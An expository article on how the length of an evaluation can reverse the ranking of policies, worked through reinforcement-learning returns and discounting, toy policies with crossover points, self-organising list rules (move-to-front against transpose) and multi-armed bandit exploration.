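# How the length of an evaluation can reverse the ranking of AI policies

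## What an evaluation horizon is and why rankings can reverse

An evaluation horizon is how long a policy runs before an evaluator scores it. A policy is any rule or system that chooses the next action from what it has observed so far, such as a rule for restocking a shop, a chess program or a language model working through a software task. Evaluators usually compare a policy with a baseline, which may be a simpler method, another model or a person, and the horizon they choose can determine which scores higher. A policy may be ahead of the baseline after fifty steps and behind it after five hundred, even though neither has changed and both were measured correctly. The horizon at which the ranking of two policies reverses is called their crossover point.

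### Returns and horizons

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Time runs in steps. At each step $t$ the policy observes something, acts, and receives a reward $r_t$, a number that may be negative. One run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game of chess, is an episode. The return over $H$ steps is the sum of the rewards:

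$$G_H = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H$$

Because most tasks involve chance, evaluators compare expected returns, which they estimate by averaging over many episodes.

Some tasks have no natural end, and then the sum can grow without limit. The usual remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

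A discount factor acts as a soft horizon. The discounted return equals the expected undiscounted return of a run that stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. Such a run lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, or 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. A reward 300 steps away still keeps about 5% of its weight, and *Markov flow policy* (2024) takes 300 steps as the practical horizon of the many algorithms that use 0.99.

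A single system has at least three horizons. Its training horizon is the length of episode, or the span of future reward, for which its developers optimised it. Its evaluation horizon is the length of the test. Its deployment horizon is how long it will run in real use. These often differ. Developers commonly train with discounting and then report scores without it, which *Markov flow policy* calls "train-test bias". The mismatch does not always matter. *Completion vs Optimality* (2026), a study of problems in which damage accumulates, trained policies for a simulated bricklayer on spans of 13, 20, 30 or 49 years and tested them all on the full 49. The most common solution was the same at every training length, within the noise between repeated training runs.

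### A late starter

Suppose policy A earns 5 per step from the start. Policy B earns nothing for the first 20 steps, while it sets something up, and 8 per step after that. After $H$ steps, A has earned $5H$ and B has earned $8(H-20)$, for $H \geq 20$.

At step 20, A is 100 ahead. B then gains 3 on A with every step, so its payback time, the number of steps its later gains take to make up the early deficit, is 100/3, or a little over 33 steps. A still leads by 265 to 264 after 53 steps, but B leads by 272 to 270 after 54. Evaluations of 50 and 60 steps will therefore give opposite rankings, each correct for the length tested.

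With discounting, the choice between A and B depends on $\gamma$ instead of the number of steps. Over an endless run, A is worth $5/(1-\gamma)$ and B is worth $8\gamma^{20}/(1-\gamma)$, since B's income starts 20 steps late. B is therefore better when $\gamma^{20} > 5/8$, or $\gamma$ above about 0.977. A developer who optimises with a discount factor of 0.95 ends up with A, and one who uses 0.99 ends up with B, even though the rewards are identical. If $1-\gamma$ is treated as the probability that the run ends after each step, a discount factor of 0.977 gives runs of about 43 steps on average, fewer than the 54 steps B needs to overtake A in a run of fixed length. The average can be lower because a few runs last very long, and B earns enough in them to make up for the many that stop early.

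The choice of discount factor has the same effect in language model training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) analyses a small decision problem in which one policy finishes quickly and succeeds with probability $p$, while slower policies always succeed. If $p$ is 0.9 and the slower policy needs one extra step half the time and two otherwise, the quick policy wins at any discount factor below about 0.93 and loses above it. In the paper's experiments on mathematics benchmarks, discounting the reward for a correct answer made the models' reasoning substantially shorter, and accuracy stayed about the same as with undiscounted training. According to the paper's theory, this can happen because discounting only breaks ties between equally accurate policies when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

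The ranking of A and B reverses once, but the ranking of two policies can reverse many times. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) describes a choice between an immediate reward of 1 and a sequence of 0, 6 and −8 over three steps. The immediate reward scores higher in a one-step test. The sequence scores higher in a two-step test, by 6 to 1. In every longer test the immediate reward is ahead again, by 1 to −2. If rewards are discounted over the whole run, the sequence is better only when $\gamma$ is between 1/4 and 1/2. The paper also proves that, with suitable rewards, the preference between two policies can flip any number of times as the discount factor rises.

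In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the set of best policies stops changing once the discount factor $\gamma$ passes some threshold below 1. That threshold can be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) tightens the known limits on it and cites earlier constructions with $n$ states in which $1/(1-\gamma)$ must be of the order of $2^{n/3}$ to reach the threshold. At 90 states, that is about a billion. These constructions are deliberate worst cases, but they show that no single horizon is long enough for every problem.

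### A policy that can fail for good

Policy C earns 10 per step, twice as much as A. After each step it has a 2% chance of breaking permanently, and once broken it earns nothing. The chance that a failure occurs in the next step, given that none has occurred yet, is the hazard rate, and C's stays at 2% throughout. C is still working at step $t$ with probability $0.98^{t-1}$, so its expected return is

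$$10\,(1 + 0.98 + \dots + 0.98^{H-1}) = 500\,(1 - 0.98^H).$$

C's average total can never exceed 500, however long the run. Its lead over A peaks at about 78 after 35 steps. From step 36, C earns less on average than A's 5 per step, so A begins to close the gap. C is still just ahead after 80 steps, at 400.7 to 400, but falls behind after 81, at 402.7 to 405. Extending the test therefore hurts C, which started fast, even though it helped the slow-starting B.

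With all three policies in one comparison, the expected returns run as follows.

| Steps run | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 166 | C, A, B |
| 53 | 265 | 264 | 329 | C, A, B |
| 54 | 270 | 272 | 332 | C, B, A |
| 66 | 330 | 368.0 | 368.2 | C, B, A |
| 67 | 335 | 376 | 371 | B, C, A |
| 80 | 400 | 480 | 400.7 | B, C, A |
| 81 | 405 | 488 | 402.7 | B, A, C |
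| 200 | 1,000 | 1,440 | 491 | B, A, C |

The order after 81 steps is the exact reverse of the order after 53.

The figures for C are averages, but at any point in a single run C is either working at full rate or dead. C beats A in more than half of all runs in tests of up to 69 steps, and in fewer than half at 70. C's average stays above A's for another ten steps because a minority of long-lived runs pulls it up. The crossover point therefore depends on how the evaluator summarises the runs as well as on the policies.

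### Three kinds of score

All the scores so far have been running totals, like points in a game or a firm's profit. Many tests instead score only the final state, such as whether a program passes its checks when the agent stops. Ayoub and colleagues do this with an automatic checker that gives 1 if the finished text contains the correct answer and 0 if it does not. Final-state scores are also the norm for AI agents, since most benchmarks report success rates (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*). Searches and optimisation problems often call for a best-so-far score, which is the highest score reached up to a given moment. This score never falls, and it suits tasks where the policy can keep its best attempt and discard the rest.

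A crossover in one of these scores need not appear in another. If the evaluator counts only the reward from the last step of the test, B passes A at step 21, 33 steps earlier than on the running total, and A passes C at step 36 on average, 45 steps earlier than on the total. If the score is the best single-step reward so far, C gets 10 at the first step and keeps it even after it breaks, so neither A nor B ever catches it. That is a fair result if the product is a design that someone can save and use later. If the policy has to go on working, the best-so-far score is misleading because it leaves out C's only flaw, which is that it breaks.

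### A long test and a long task

"Horizon" has a second meaning in AI evaluation that is easy to confuse with the first. The non-profit evaluator METR publishes a widely shared chart of "time horizons" for AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This measures a task's difficulty, not how long the model ran, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row could make a very long test, but they count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, notes that people often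 misinterpreted the original chart.

Human working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model's advance from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than its advance from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

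Another way to measure a task's length is to count actions. Wang and colleagues define a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest effective actions in which the best possible policy could finish it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site takes eight actions. If an agent takes 50 actions on a short task because it keeps failing at the same sub-task, the task's intrinsic horizon is still short.

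Length can still cause failure when no step gets harder. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect with a repetitive task. Language models received a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers, then one word per turn, and had to look up each word's number and add it to a running sum. If a model gets each step right with constant probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake, it completes $t$ steps without error with probability $p^t$. The chance of an error-free run drops below one half at about 69 steps for a model with 99% accuracy per step, and at about 693 steps for one with 99.9%. A one-step test would show these two models as nearly equal despite this tenfold difference.

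The models did worse than this formula predicts. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. Accuracy on individual turns declined as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, and the more they planted, the more new mistakes the models made. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. C's hazard rate was constant by assumption, but a real policy's may climb during a run, and a short test gives little warning of it.

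### Four causes of reversal

Reversals have four common causes, which can act together.

1. Early costs that pay back later. B is the pure case: it gives up 100 units of reward in its first 20 steps and needs 33 more to recover them.
2. Learning at different speeds. A policy can itself be a learning algorithm, which changes its choices as observations come in. One that settles quickly on a decent option will lead one that is still trying alternatives, until the slower learner finds something better. Analysts often track this with regret, which is how much less a policy has earned than the best fixed choice would have earned over the same period.
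3. Damage or risk that accumulates. C is an example, and so is a language model whose early errors make later ones more likely.
4. Behaviour that responds to a known end. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, the description of a standard software library for reinforcement learning, give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the task really ends at the finish line, a policy loses nothing by crossing it on course for a crash. If the end is mere truncation, a cut-off because time has run out, training pushes the policy to drive as though the race would continue, which is slower and safer.

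A, B and C behave the same way at step 50 whether the test lasts 50 steps or 500, so one 500-step run contains the result of every shorter test. If a policy can tell how much time remains, it may act differently in tests of different lengths, so the evaluator has to run each length separately.

A short safety test can miss rare failures. A policy with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each step will pass a 50-step test about 95% of the time, but will fail at least once in more than 99% of deployments that last 5,000 steps. A test with a visible end can also mislead in either direction, because it may provoke harmful behaviour that would not occur in open-ended use, or suppress behaviour that is useful only over a longer run.

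## Ordering a list: move-to-front against transpose

The list update problem is small enough to show exactly where the ranking of two policies reverses. A computer keeps $n$ items in a list, and requests for them arrive one at a time. To serve a request, it searches from the front until it finds the item, which takes one step for each position it checks. It may then move the requested item forward without adding to the step count, but any other swap of two neighbours counts as one step. A policy is a rule for rearranging the list, and fewer total steps is better.

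The savings can be large in practice. The 1985 survey *Self-Organizing Linear Search*, by Hester and Hirschberg, describes a circuit simulator that spent five minutes on setup, mostly searching one such list. Adding about six lines of code to rearrange the list after each search cut the setup time to thirty seconds.

The literature mostly studies two rules for reordering a list. Move-to-front moves the requested item to the front of the list and leaves the others in the same order. Transpose swaps the requested item with the one just ahead of it. Neither rule keeps any record of past requests other than the order of the list.

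### Cost in the long run

Suppose first that requests are independent and that item $i$ has the same probability $p_i$ every time. The best fixed order lists the items from most to least popular, but the computer does not have the probabilities.

Under move-to-front, item $i$ stands ahead of item $j$ if the latest request for $i$ came after the latest request for $j$. In the long run this has probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. An item's position is 1 plus the number of items ahead of it, and each pair can add to the cost in two ways: a request for $i$ when $j$ is ahead, or the reverse. Together these add $2p_ip_j/(p_i+p_j)$, so the long-run expected cost per request is

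$$1 + 2\sum_{i<j}\frac{p_i p_j}{p_i+p_j}.$$

Rivest's *On Self-Organizing Sequential Search Heuristics* (1976) proved that, in the long run, searches take no more steps on average under transpose than under move-to-front. If two orders of the list differ only in that $i$ and $j$, $d$ positions apart, have swapped places, then under transpose the order with $i$ ahead is $(p_i/p_j)^d$ times as likely as the other. Under move-to-front, the overall odds that $i$ is ahead of $j$ are $p_i/p_j$. Transpose is therefore more reliable at keeping a popular item ahead of an unpopular one, especially when they are far apart. The two rules tie only if the list has two items or all the items ever requested are equally popular.

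Rivest also conjectured that no rule without extra memory could beat transpose. A six-item counterexample refuted this in 1982, but *Transposition Is Nearly Optimal for IID List Update* (Coester, 2026) proves that the long-run cost of transpose is at most 1 more than that of the best fixed order, whatever the probabilities. On a long list, transpose can cost much less than move-to-front. With 1,000 items whose popularity follows Zipf's law, meaning that the $i$-th most popular has probability proportional to $1/i$, the best fixed order costs about 134 per request, transpose at most 135, and move-to-front about 185.

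### Two crossover points

These results are limits, but a test has a finite length. Suppose three items, A, B and C, have request probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Rivest used the same probabilities to compare the long-run average number of items examined per request, which is about 1.721 for move-to-front, 1.675 for transpose and 1.5 for the best fixed order. If the list starts in the worst order, C, B, A, the expected numbers of items examined, calculated exactly and then rounded, are as follows.

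| Request number | Move-to-front, this request | Transpose, this request | Move-to-front, total so far | Transpose, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.500 | 2.500 | 2.500 | 2.500 |
| 2 | 1.960 | 2.260 | 4.460 | 4.760 |
| 6 | 1.734 | 1.754 | 11.520 | 12.231 |
| 7 | 1.729 | 1.725 | 13.249 | 13.956 |
| 24 | 1.721 | 1.675 | 42.524 | 42.527 |
| 25 | 1.721 | 1.675 | 44.245 | 44.202 |
| 100 | 1.721 | 1.675 | 173.352 | 169.827 |

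Move-to-front leads early because the first request is probably for A, which it brings straight to the front. Transpose needs at least two requests to do the same. From the seventh request onwards, transpose performs better per request, but by then it is 0.71 behind in total and does not catch up until the 25th.

After 7 requests, therefore, a list that has used transpose from the start takes less searching per request than one that has used move-to-front. A run must reach 25 requests before transpose is the better choice in total searching. The crossover in the total must come later because move-to-front's cumulative lead is largest just when transpose starts to take less searching per request.

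In a 15-request test, move-to-front wins if the evaluator scores all the requests, but transpose wins if the evaluator discards the first six as a warm-up, a common practice when the aim is to measure steady performance. Discarding them is sound for a list that will be used for months, but misleading for one that a program rebuilds every 15 requests.

The starting order matters as much as the length. In *An interesting spectral gap problem, from Jim Fill*, notes written in 2003, Fill (2025) gives the intuition that transpose does better when the list is already in good order and worse when it is in bad order, because it moves items so little. The example is consistent with this. If the list starts as A, B, C, the average search cost of the second request is 1.61 under transpose and 1.66 under move-to-front, and transpose stays ahead from then on, so there is no crossover.

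### How fast each rule settles

*Heuristics That Dynamically Organize Data Structures* (Bitner, 1979) introduced "overwork" to measure the effect of a slow start. Overwork is the total extra cost a rule incurs before it settles, or the area between its expected cost curve and its long-run cost. In the three-item example, starting from the worst order, overwork is about 1.21 for move-to-front and 2.33 for transpose. Transpose makes up this difference of 1.12 at a long-run rate of 0.046 per request, which takes just over 24 requests, so the totals cross at the 25th.

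Bitner usually assumed a random starting order. One of his cases, reported by Hester and Hirschberg, isolates how fast each rule settles. One item is never requested and all the others are equally popular, so both rules have the same average search length in the long run. Searches are longer than necessary only while the unrequested item is ahead of others. Under move-to-front, a request for any item behind the unrequested one moves that item ahead of it. Under transpose, only a request for the item directly behind it does so. Overwork is $(n-1)/2$ for move-to-front and $(n^2-1)/6$ for transpose, or about 50 against 1,667 for a list of 100 items.

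Longer lists therefore need much longer tests. Bitner found that transpose becomes more efficient per request than move-to-front only after a number of requests that grows with the square of the list's length, so a list ten times as long needs roughly a hundred times as many. Tenenbaum's 1978 simulation, also in Hester and Hirschberg's survey, fixed the test at 12,000 Zipf-distributed requests and varied the length of the list. It compared rules that move the requested item forward by one to seven places. Moving it one place, which is transpose, was best for lists of up to 64 items. The best distance then grew steadily with the list, reaching seven places at 205 to 230 items.

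Bitner's remedy was a hybrid that begins with move-to-front and later switches to transpose. Suppose the list in the three-item example uses move-to-front for the first two requests and transpose from then on. The expected search length per request matches pure move-to-front for three requests and is shorter from the fourth. The hybrid's expected total is also lower than pure transpose's from the second request on, so neither pure rule beats it at any test length. But choosing that switching time requires knowing the probabilities and the starting order. Had the list begun in the best order, the same two move-to-front steps would have made the expected search length for the third request 1.70 instead of 1.64. Bitner could suggest only switching somewhere between the order of $n$ and $n^2$ requests, which Hester and Hirschberg describe as a guess based on Zipf's law.

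How long transpose can take in the worst case remained open until 2026. The order of the list can take a very long time to settle. In Fill's example, each item is half as popular as the one before. With 30 such items, if the last two are in the wrong order, they stay that way until someone requests the more popular of the two, which happens about once in 500 million requests. But this mistake adds less than a billionth to the expected cost. Mizgerd (2026), in *Transposition achieves OPT+O(1) in polynomial time for IID list update*, proved more generally that for a list of $n$ items, from any starting order and with any probabilities, the expected cost is within 1,250 of the optimum after $n^{29}$ requests. Mizgerd did not try to reduce either number. The bound is too large to help in deciding how long a test should be (for ten items it is $10^{29}$ requests), but it shows that the time transpose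 needs to get this close to the optimum is bounded by a function of the list's length alone.

### Requests in the worst possible order

All of this assumes independent requests. Sleator and Tarjan (1985), in *Amortized Efficiency of List Update and Paging Rules*, dropped that assumption and asked how each rule performs on the worst possible sequence. Their approach became the foundation of competitive analysis, which compares an online algorithm, one that sees requests only as they arrive, with the best algorithm that knows the whole sequence in advance. The competitive ratio is the largest ratio of the online algorithm's cost to the other's, apart from a fixed starting allowance. This standard is stricter than regret because the algorithm used for comparison may keep rearranging its list.

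Transpose has no finite competitive ratio that covers lists of every length. If requests alternate between the last two items of a 100-item list, starting with the last, transpose swaps the two after each request, so the next item requested is always in position 100. Every request takes 100 steps, for as long as the test runs. Move-to-front takes 100 steps for each of the first two requests and 2 for each one after that, while a fixed order with those two items in front averages 1.5. The ratio of transpose's steps to the fixed order's grows with the length of the list.

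Transpose does badly here because strict alternation never repeats a request, not because of how often each item is requested. If a coin toss chose between the same two items each time, about half the requests would repeat the previous one, and each repeat would move an item one place further forward. The pair would gradually reach the front, and transpose would also end up averaging 1.5 per request.

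Sleator and Tarjan proved that move-to-front, by contrast, never takes more than about twice as many steps as any rival method, even one that knows every future request. They did this by tracking how many pairs of items appear in opposite orders in the two methods' lists.

1. Suppose the requested item is in position $k$ in the move-to-front list and position $i$ in the rival's. Of the $k-1$ items ahead of it in the first list, let $x$ be behind it in the rival's.
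2. Moving the item to the front settles those $x$ disagreements and creates $k-1-x$ new ones.
3. The cost of the request plus the change in disagreements is $k + (k-1-x) - x$, or $2(k-x)-1$.
4. The other $k-1-x$ items are ahead of the requested item in both lists, so there can be at most $i-1$ of them. The sum in step 3 is therefore at most $2i-1$, less than twice what the rival pays for the search.

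If the rival then moves the item forward at no cost, disagreements fall. Any other swap costs the rival 1 and adds at most 1 disagreement. A high-cost request for move-to-front thus brings its list closer to the rival's, and such requests cannot keep recurring unless the rival incurs costs too. Over a whole run, move-to-front costs at most twice the rival's total, plus the number of disagreements at the start. For 100 items that number is at most 4,950, which becomes negligible in a long run. Coester notes that no deterministic online rule can achieve a ratio below 2.

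Rivest's theorem applies only in the limit of an endless run. Sleator and Tarjan's bound holds for a run of any length, but it is loose. In the three-item example, it allows move-to-front's searches to be about twice as long as transpose's, although the actual long-run difference is under 3%.

### When popularity changes

Sleator and Tarjan report that move-to-front does much better than transpose in practice. One reason they give is that move-to-front settles faster, but they find a second reason more compelling. Bentley and McGeoch showed that, given a suitable starting order, move-to-front takes at most twice as long as the best fixed order on any sequence of requests, a result that Sleator and Tarjan's own theorem generalises. Transpose has no such guarantee. Bentley and McGeoch also tested the rules on real data, counting each word of a Pascal program or an English text as a request.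 Transpose did worse than a rule that sorts items by how often they have been requested, while move-to-front was competitive with that rule and sometimes better. Sleator and Tarjan think this suggests that some real sequences have high locality, meaning that a recently requested item is likely to come up again soon.

Those tests cannot fully separate the effect of locality from that of slow settling, because they were short for the size of the lists. According to Hester and Hirschberg's table, the ten files contained between 100 and 1,590 distinct words, and none had more than about ten requests per distinct word. If the crossover grows with the square of the list's length, transpose may well have lost even without locality. Transpose had done better in Rivest's simulations, which used independent requests and lists of at most 12 items. The published comparison ran 5,000 requests on a list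 of seven.

Even without locality, changing probabilities can stop transpose from ever catching up. Suppose that A and C in the three-item example swap probabilities at regular intervals. Each swap leaves a well-ordered list badly ordered, and both rules have to reorder it. Move-to-front saves about 0.88 over transpose in each recovery, and transpose makes up 0.046 per request afterwards, so transpose needs about 19 requests between swaps to break even. If the swap comes every 15 requests, move-to-front wins, and its lead keeps growing however long the test runs. If the swap comes every 25 requests, transpose wins in the long run.

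A rule with a longer memory does better while probabilities are stable but worse after they change. *Self-Organizing Lists and Independent References* (Hofri and Shachnai, 1988) shows that sorting items by their request counts eventually reaches the best fixed order. In the example, this brings the cost down to 1.5, below both other rules. But after 1,000 requests, A's count will be about 600 and C's about 100. If the two then swap probabilities, C gains on A by an average of only half a request at a time, so the list keeps A ahead of C for roughly another 1,000 requests.

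## Bandit problems: when too little exploration wins

In a bandit problem, what a policy observes depends on what it chooses, whereas every rule for ordering a list sees the same requests. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, each giving random rewards with an unknown average. At every step, the policy picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. It can exploit, by picking the arm that looks best so far, or explore, by trying another arm that may be better. Exploring usually reduces immediate reward and helps only if enough steps remain to use what it reveals. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, considered clinical trials a worthier setting than slot machines. In their example, each patient in a long sequence receives one of several treatments of unknown efficacy.

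If arm $j$ pays $\mu_j$ on average and the best arm pays $\mu^*$, the expected regret after $T$ steps is

$$R_T = T\mu^* - E[r_1 + \dots + r_T] = \sum_j (\mu^* - \mu_j)\,E[N_j(T)],$$

where $N_j(T)$ is the number of times the policy has picked arm $j$. Each pick of a worse arm adds the gap between that arm and the best one. In the same problem, lower expected regret always means higher expected return, so the two measures have the same crossover points.

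### Four rules

The greedy rule tries each arm once and from then on picks the arm with the highest average so far. Suppose two arms pay 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5, and otherwise 0. In 20% of runs (0.4 × 0.5), the better arm pays nothing on its only try while the worse arm pays. The better arm's average then stays at 0 and the worse arm's stays above 0, so the greedy rule never returns to the better arm. These runs alone add 0.02 to expected regret at every later step, so regret grows linearly with $T$.

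Explore-then-commit tries each arm $n$ times, then spends the rest of the run on the arm with the higher average reward. A larger $n$ makes choosing the wrong arm less likely, but for any fixed $n$ some chance of error remains, so regret still grows linearly with the length of the run.

An upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average. A common version picks the arm with the highest value of

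$$\text{average reward} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N}},$$

where $t$ is the current step and $N$ is the number of times the policy has tried that arm. At step 100, the bonus is 0.96 for an arm with 10 tries and 0.32 for one with 90. The bonus of a neglected arm keeps rising with $t$, so the rule eventually returns to every arm, but more and more rarely.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's unknown average. At each step it draws a random value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. An arm that has been tried only a few times has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is tried again. As evidence accumulates, the distributions narrow, and the best arm has the highest draw at nearly every step.

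For suitable versions of UCB and Thompson sampling, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps $T$, so extending a run from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles the regret.

### A crossover near 620 steps

Take the arms that pay with probability 0.6 and 0.5 again. A hasty policy tries each 10 times and commits, and a patient one tries each 200 times. If $p_n$ is the probability of committing to the worse arm after $n$ tries of each, then for $T \geq 2n$

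$$R_T = 0.1\,n + 0.1\,(T-2n)\,p_n.$$

To estimate $p_n$, consider the difference between the two observed averages. Its mean is 0.1 and its variance is $(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5)/n = 0.49/n$, which makes its standard deviation $0.7/\sqrt{n}$. The policy commits to the worse arm when the difference comes out negative. Treating the difference as normally distributed gives

$$p_n \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.1}{0.7/\sqrt{n}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{n}}{7}\right),$$

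where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. This is 32.6% for $n=10$ and 2.17% for $n=200$. Exact binomial probabilities, with a coin toss to break ties, are 32.8% and 2.20%.

The hasty policy's expected regret is therefore about $0.35 + 0.0326T$. The patient policy's is about $19.1 + 0.0022T$ once $T$ reaches 400. The two are equal at about 620 steps (613 with the exact probabilities). The table also gives the best $n$ for each length, under the same approximation.

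| Steps | Regret, 10 tries each | Regret, 200 tries each | Best number of tries each | Regret with that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 15 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 13.4 | 20.0 | 52 | 9.7 |
| 620 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 72 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 32.9 | 21.3 | 99 | 16.1 |
| 10,000 | 326 | 40.8 | 275 | 35.9 |

At 10,000 steps the hasty policy's average regret is eight times the patient policy's, but in about two thirds of runs the hasty policy does better. In those runs it commits to the better arm and its regret is only 1, all from exploration, while the patient policy's regret is always at least 20. In the remaining third the hasty policy's regret is about 999. An evaluator who compares median runs will never see a crossover, and one who does only a few runs may miss it.

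### The least regret a good rule can have

Lai and Robbins proved a limit on how slowly regret can grow. It applies to any rule whose regret grows more slowly than every power of $T$ on every problem in the family considered. This condition excludes rules such as "always pick arm 1", which has no regret when arm 1 happens to be best. For all rules that meet it,

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R_T}{\ln T} \;\geq\; \sum_{j:\,\mu_j<\mu^*}\frac{\mu^*-\mu_j}{I(\mu_j,\mu^*)}.$$

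The quantity $I$ measures how quickly observations reveal that an arm's average is $\mu_j$ and not $\mu^*$. For rewards of 0 or 1 it is

$$I(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

In words, a rule that does well on every problem must try each worse arm at least about $(\ln T)/I$ times. The proof compares the original problem with a second one in which the worse arm is slightly better than the original best arm. A rule that tries the arm less often cannot reliably tell the two problems apart, so it would also rarely try the arm in the second problem, where doing so loses a lot of reward.

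For averages of 0.5 and 0.6, $I$ is about 0.0204. The worse arm needs about $49\ln T$ tries, so regret grows at least like $4.9\ln T$. That comes to 45 at 10,000 steps, more than the 35.9 in the table. The table's figure can be lower because the bound describes a limit as $T$ grows, and the table's rule is tuned with both $T$ and the gap size. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) points out that finite experiments often produce regret below the Lai–Robbins figure.

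Their paper also measures how much committing increases regret. With two arms, normally distributed rewards of variance 1 and an unknown gap $\Delta$ between the averages, the best rules that never commit have regret of about $(2\ln T)/\Delta$ in the long run. The best explore-then-commit rules have twice that, even if they use the data to choose when to stop exploring. A policy that has committed to an arm cannot switch if that arm turns out to be worse than it first looked. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates the explore-then-commit limits, $(4\ln T)/\Delta$ for an unknown gap and $(\ln T)/\Delta$ for a known one.

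### Telling the policy how long it has

The best number of tries in the table rises from 15 to 275 as the run gets longer. A policy that knows $T$ can use this. One of the rules that Garivier and colleagues study alternates between two arms and stops exploring after $t$ steps if the averages differ by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(T/t)}{t}}.$$

After 100 steps, the threshold for ending exploration is a lead of 0.43 if the run will last 1,000 steps and 0.74 if it will last 100,000. A lead of 0.5 would therefore end exploration in the 1,000-step run but not in the 100,000-step run. This means the first 1,000 steps of the longer run do not show how the rule would score in a 1,000-step test.

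An any-time algorithm does not know $T$ and has to do reasonably well whenever the run stops. The UCB formula above is any-time because its bonus uses the current step rather than $T$. In *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Lai (1987) designed confidence-bound rules for a fixed horizon. These rules are optimal in the limit and also did very well in simulations over moderate horizons.

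A known-horizon algorithm can be made any-time by guessing a horizon, running to the end of it, and restarting with a longer guess. *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) describes this "doubling trick" as a full restart, so the algorithm discards what it has learned. If regret is logarithmic, doubling the guess each time can make total regret grow like $(\ln T)^2$, because there are about $\log_2 T$ restarts, each adding regret of up to order $\ln T$. Squaring the guess instead, with runs of 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 steps and so on, keeps total regret to at most four times that of the known-horizon algorithm, according to *Optimal Sequential Recommendations* (2025). The restarts still affect a comparison, because a test may end just after one, while the algorithm is exploring from scratch.

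### When the greedy rule is good enough

With many arms, the greedy rule can explore enough by accident. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies problems in which the number of arms $k$ is at least $\sqrt{T}$. It also assumes that near-best arms are reasonably common, in that the chance of an arm's average lying within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the maximum is proportional to $\varepsilon$. If bad luck makes the greedy rule drop one good arm, it probably still has another that is almost as good. UCB, meanwhile, spends much of the run checking arms that are clearly not the best.

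The simulations lasted 20,000 steps. With 1,000 arms, normally distributed noise and average rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, UCB had 5.6 times the greedy rule's regret and Thompson sampling had 3.0 times. The Thompson figure overstates the greedy rule's advantage, because Thompson sampling started from incorrect assumptions about the arms. With rewards of 0 or 1 and correct assumptions, its regret was only 12% higher than the greedy rule's. A greedy rule restricted to a random subset of the arms did even better in almost every setting, because trying every arm even once takes up much of a short run.

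Whether a problem has "many arms" depends on its horizon. A thousand arms count as many for runs of up to a million steps, but eight arms do so only up to 64. For rewards of 0 or 1, and ignoring logarithms, Bayati and colleagues proved regret bounds that grow like the larger of $k$ and $T/k$ for the greedy rule and like $k$ for UCB. With a fixed number of arms, UCB's guarantee becomes better after about $k^2$ steps, though this is only a rough guide to where the actual crossover falls. When they cut the number of arms from 300 to 8 in a separate simulation with 8,000 steps, the greedy rule became much worse. Jedor and Louëdec (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, likewise found that the greedy rule's theoretical disadvantage is smaller over shorter horizons.

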